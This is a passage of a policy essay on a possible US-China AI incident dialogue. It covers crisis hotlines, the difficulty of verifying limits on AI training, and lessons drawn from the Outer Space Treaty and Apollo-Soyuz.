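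A channel could be useful even if the two countries never agree on rules. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, warns that either government could mistake a cyberattack involving AI for deliberate escalation. If a criminal used an American model to shut down part of China's power grid, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington was responsible, and a prompt warning from American officials might prevent retaliation. Beijing would be more likely to believe that warning if the two sides had already exchanged accurate ones about smaller incidents.

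Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a permanent forum with regular meetings and a narrow subject. It draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. The agreement has lasted, but China cancelled its meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI dialogue could be cancelled in the same way, just when it was most needed.

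ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* gives another reason for doubt. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Some people have compared the new AI channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That link, a teleprinter line opened in 1963, helped during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when both governments used it to explain what they were doing. The equipment for an AI channel should be easy to provide, but each government also has to authorize someone to answer.

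Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, doubts that the two countries will go much further. She told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as valuable in global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Bessent's comments support her view. In early September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

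Kreps's objection is strongest against an agreement to slow down or limit AI and much weaker against an exchange of warnings, since neither side would lose its place in the race by sharing them. Tsinghua CISS proposes starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists, since neither government wants them to have advanced hacking tools or help with biological weapons. This is probably the most promising subject for the dialogue.

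### What either side could verify

Each government would want proof that the other was keeping any agreement to limit AI, and that proof would be hard to get. During the Cold War, American and Soviet satellites could photograph missile silos, and analysts could count them. A finished AI model is a file. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive and could be copied over a 10-gigabit connection in under 40 minutes. If a country promised to delete a dangerous model, inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy.

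Training a model is harder to hide because it needs so many chips. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, its cooling equipment and its power supply, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. Dangerous training could also soon be possible at smaller sites. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, the power needed for a training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall from 45 megawatts to about 1.3 within two years, and a site that small could fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

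Occasional inspections would probably miss a forbidden training run. If a country had 100 large data centres and inspectors could visit ten a year at random, they would make only two or three visits during a 90-day run, and their chance of visiting the right site in time would be about 2.5 percent. They would do much better if the chips kept reliable records. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. An inspector could later rerun a short stretch of the training and check whether the result matched what the developer had declared. This would work only if inspectors knew where the chips were and the developer could not tamper with the records.

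Private ownership makes inspections harder to arrange. Trump cannot simply open Anthropic's data centres to Chinese inspectors, and the company would fear losing its secrets to the rivals it accuses of distilling its models. China's registration rules cover only services offered to the public, so a model used only inside a company can go unregistered. Both governments would probably need new laws before they could promise each other regular inspections.

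Some promises would still be easier to check than others:

| Promise | What the other government could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of serious incidents | Attacks with victims outside the country | Accidents inside a company |
| Test models before release | Published results, and its own tests of the released model | Models that companies keep for internal use |
| Keep humans in control of major military decisions | Written rules and some military exercises | What the software does in a war |
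| Limit the largest training runs | Chip sales, satellite photographs and electricity use | Small, hidden or rented data centres |

The first three are close to what Bessent has described. The military promise would be especially hard to check, because a drone that needs an officer's approval can look the same as one that does not. An officer who has five seconds to approve a target is involved in the decision but provides little safeguard. But each leader already has a strong reason to stop a machine from starting a war, so the promise depends less on inspections than a limit on training would.

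### Lessons from two space agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, while they were spending heavily on Moon rockets. The treaty lets countries visit each other's bases on the Moon but has no system for inspecting satellites in orbit. It shows that rivals can agree to give up a weapon with very little inspection.

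Both sides could accept this because they gave up little. Missiles on land and in submarines were more accurate and easier to control than bombs in orbit would have been. Each country could also track the other's satellites, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had badly frightened both. The two governments could carry out what they signed because they owned or controlled nearly everything in orbit.

Even so, the wording left a gap. The Soviet Union was testing a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead most of the way around the Earth and bring it down before it completed an orbit. In November 1967 the US government said that these tests did not break the treaty. The AI negotiators have a lot to define, because "incident" and "major" are much less clear than "orbit".

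A promise to keep humans in charge of major military decisions resembles the ban on orbital weapons, because it asks both sides to give up something they probably do not want. Limiting frontier models would require them to give up far more. The other conditions for an agreement are also weaker now. Mythos Preview worried both governments but did not bring them close to war, and neither can monitor the other's training runs the way it could monitor satellites.

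Apollo–Soyuz depended on different conditions. Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin agreed to it in May 1972, after the United States won the race to the Moon and in the same week the two countries signed their first agreements to limit nuclear arms. The engineers had to share a docking system, but they could keep their missile technology secret. When relations worsened again, the cooperation faded, and no American spacecraft docked with a Russian one for another 20 years. The AI race is still going on, and the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

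Open-weight models could make a small joint project easier than Apollo–Soyuz was. Testers in both countries could download Kimi K3, run the same safety tests and compare results without either side giving up a secret model. They would have to be careful with tests of hacking or biology, since the methods might help an attacker. Jointly testing an American frontier model would be harder, because the developer would have to agree and the US government might treat the access as an export.
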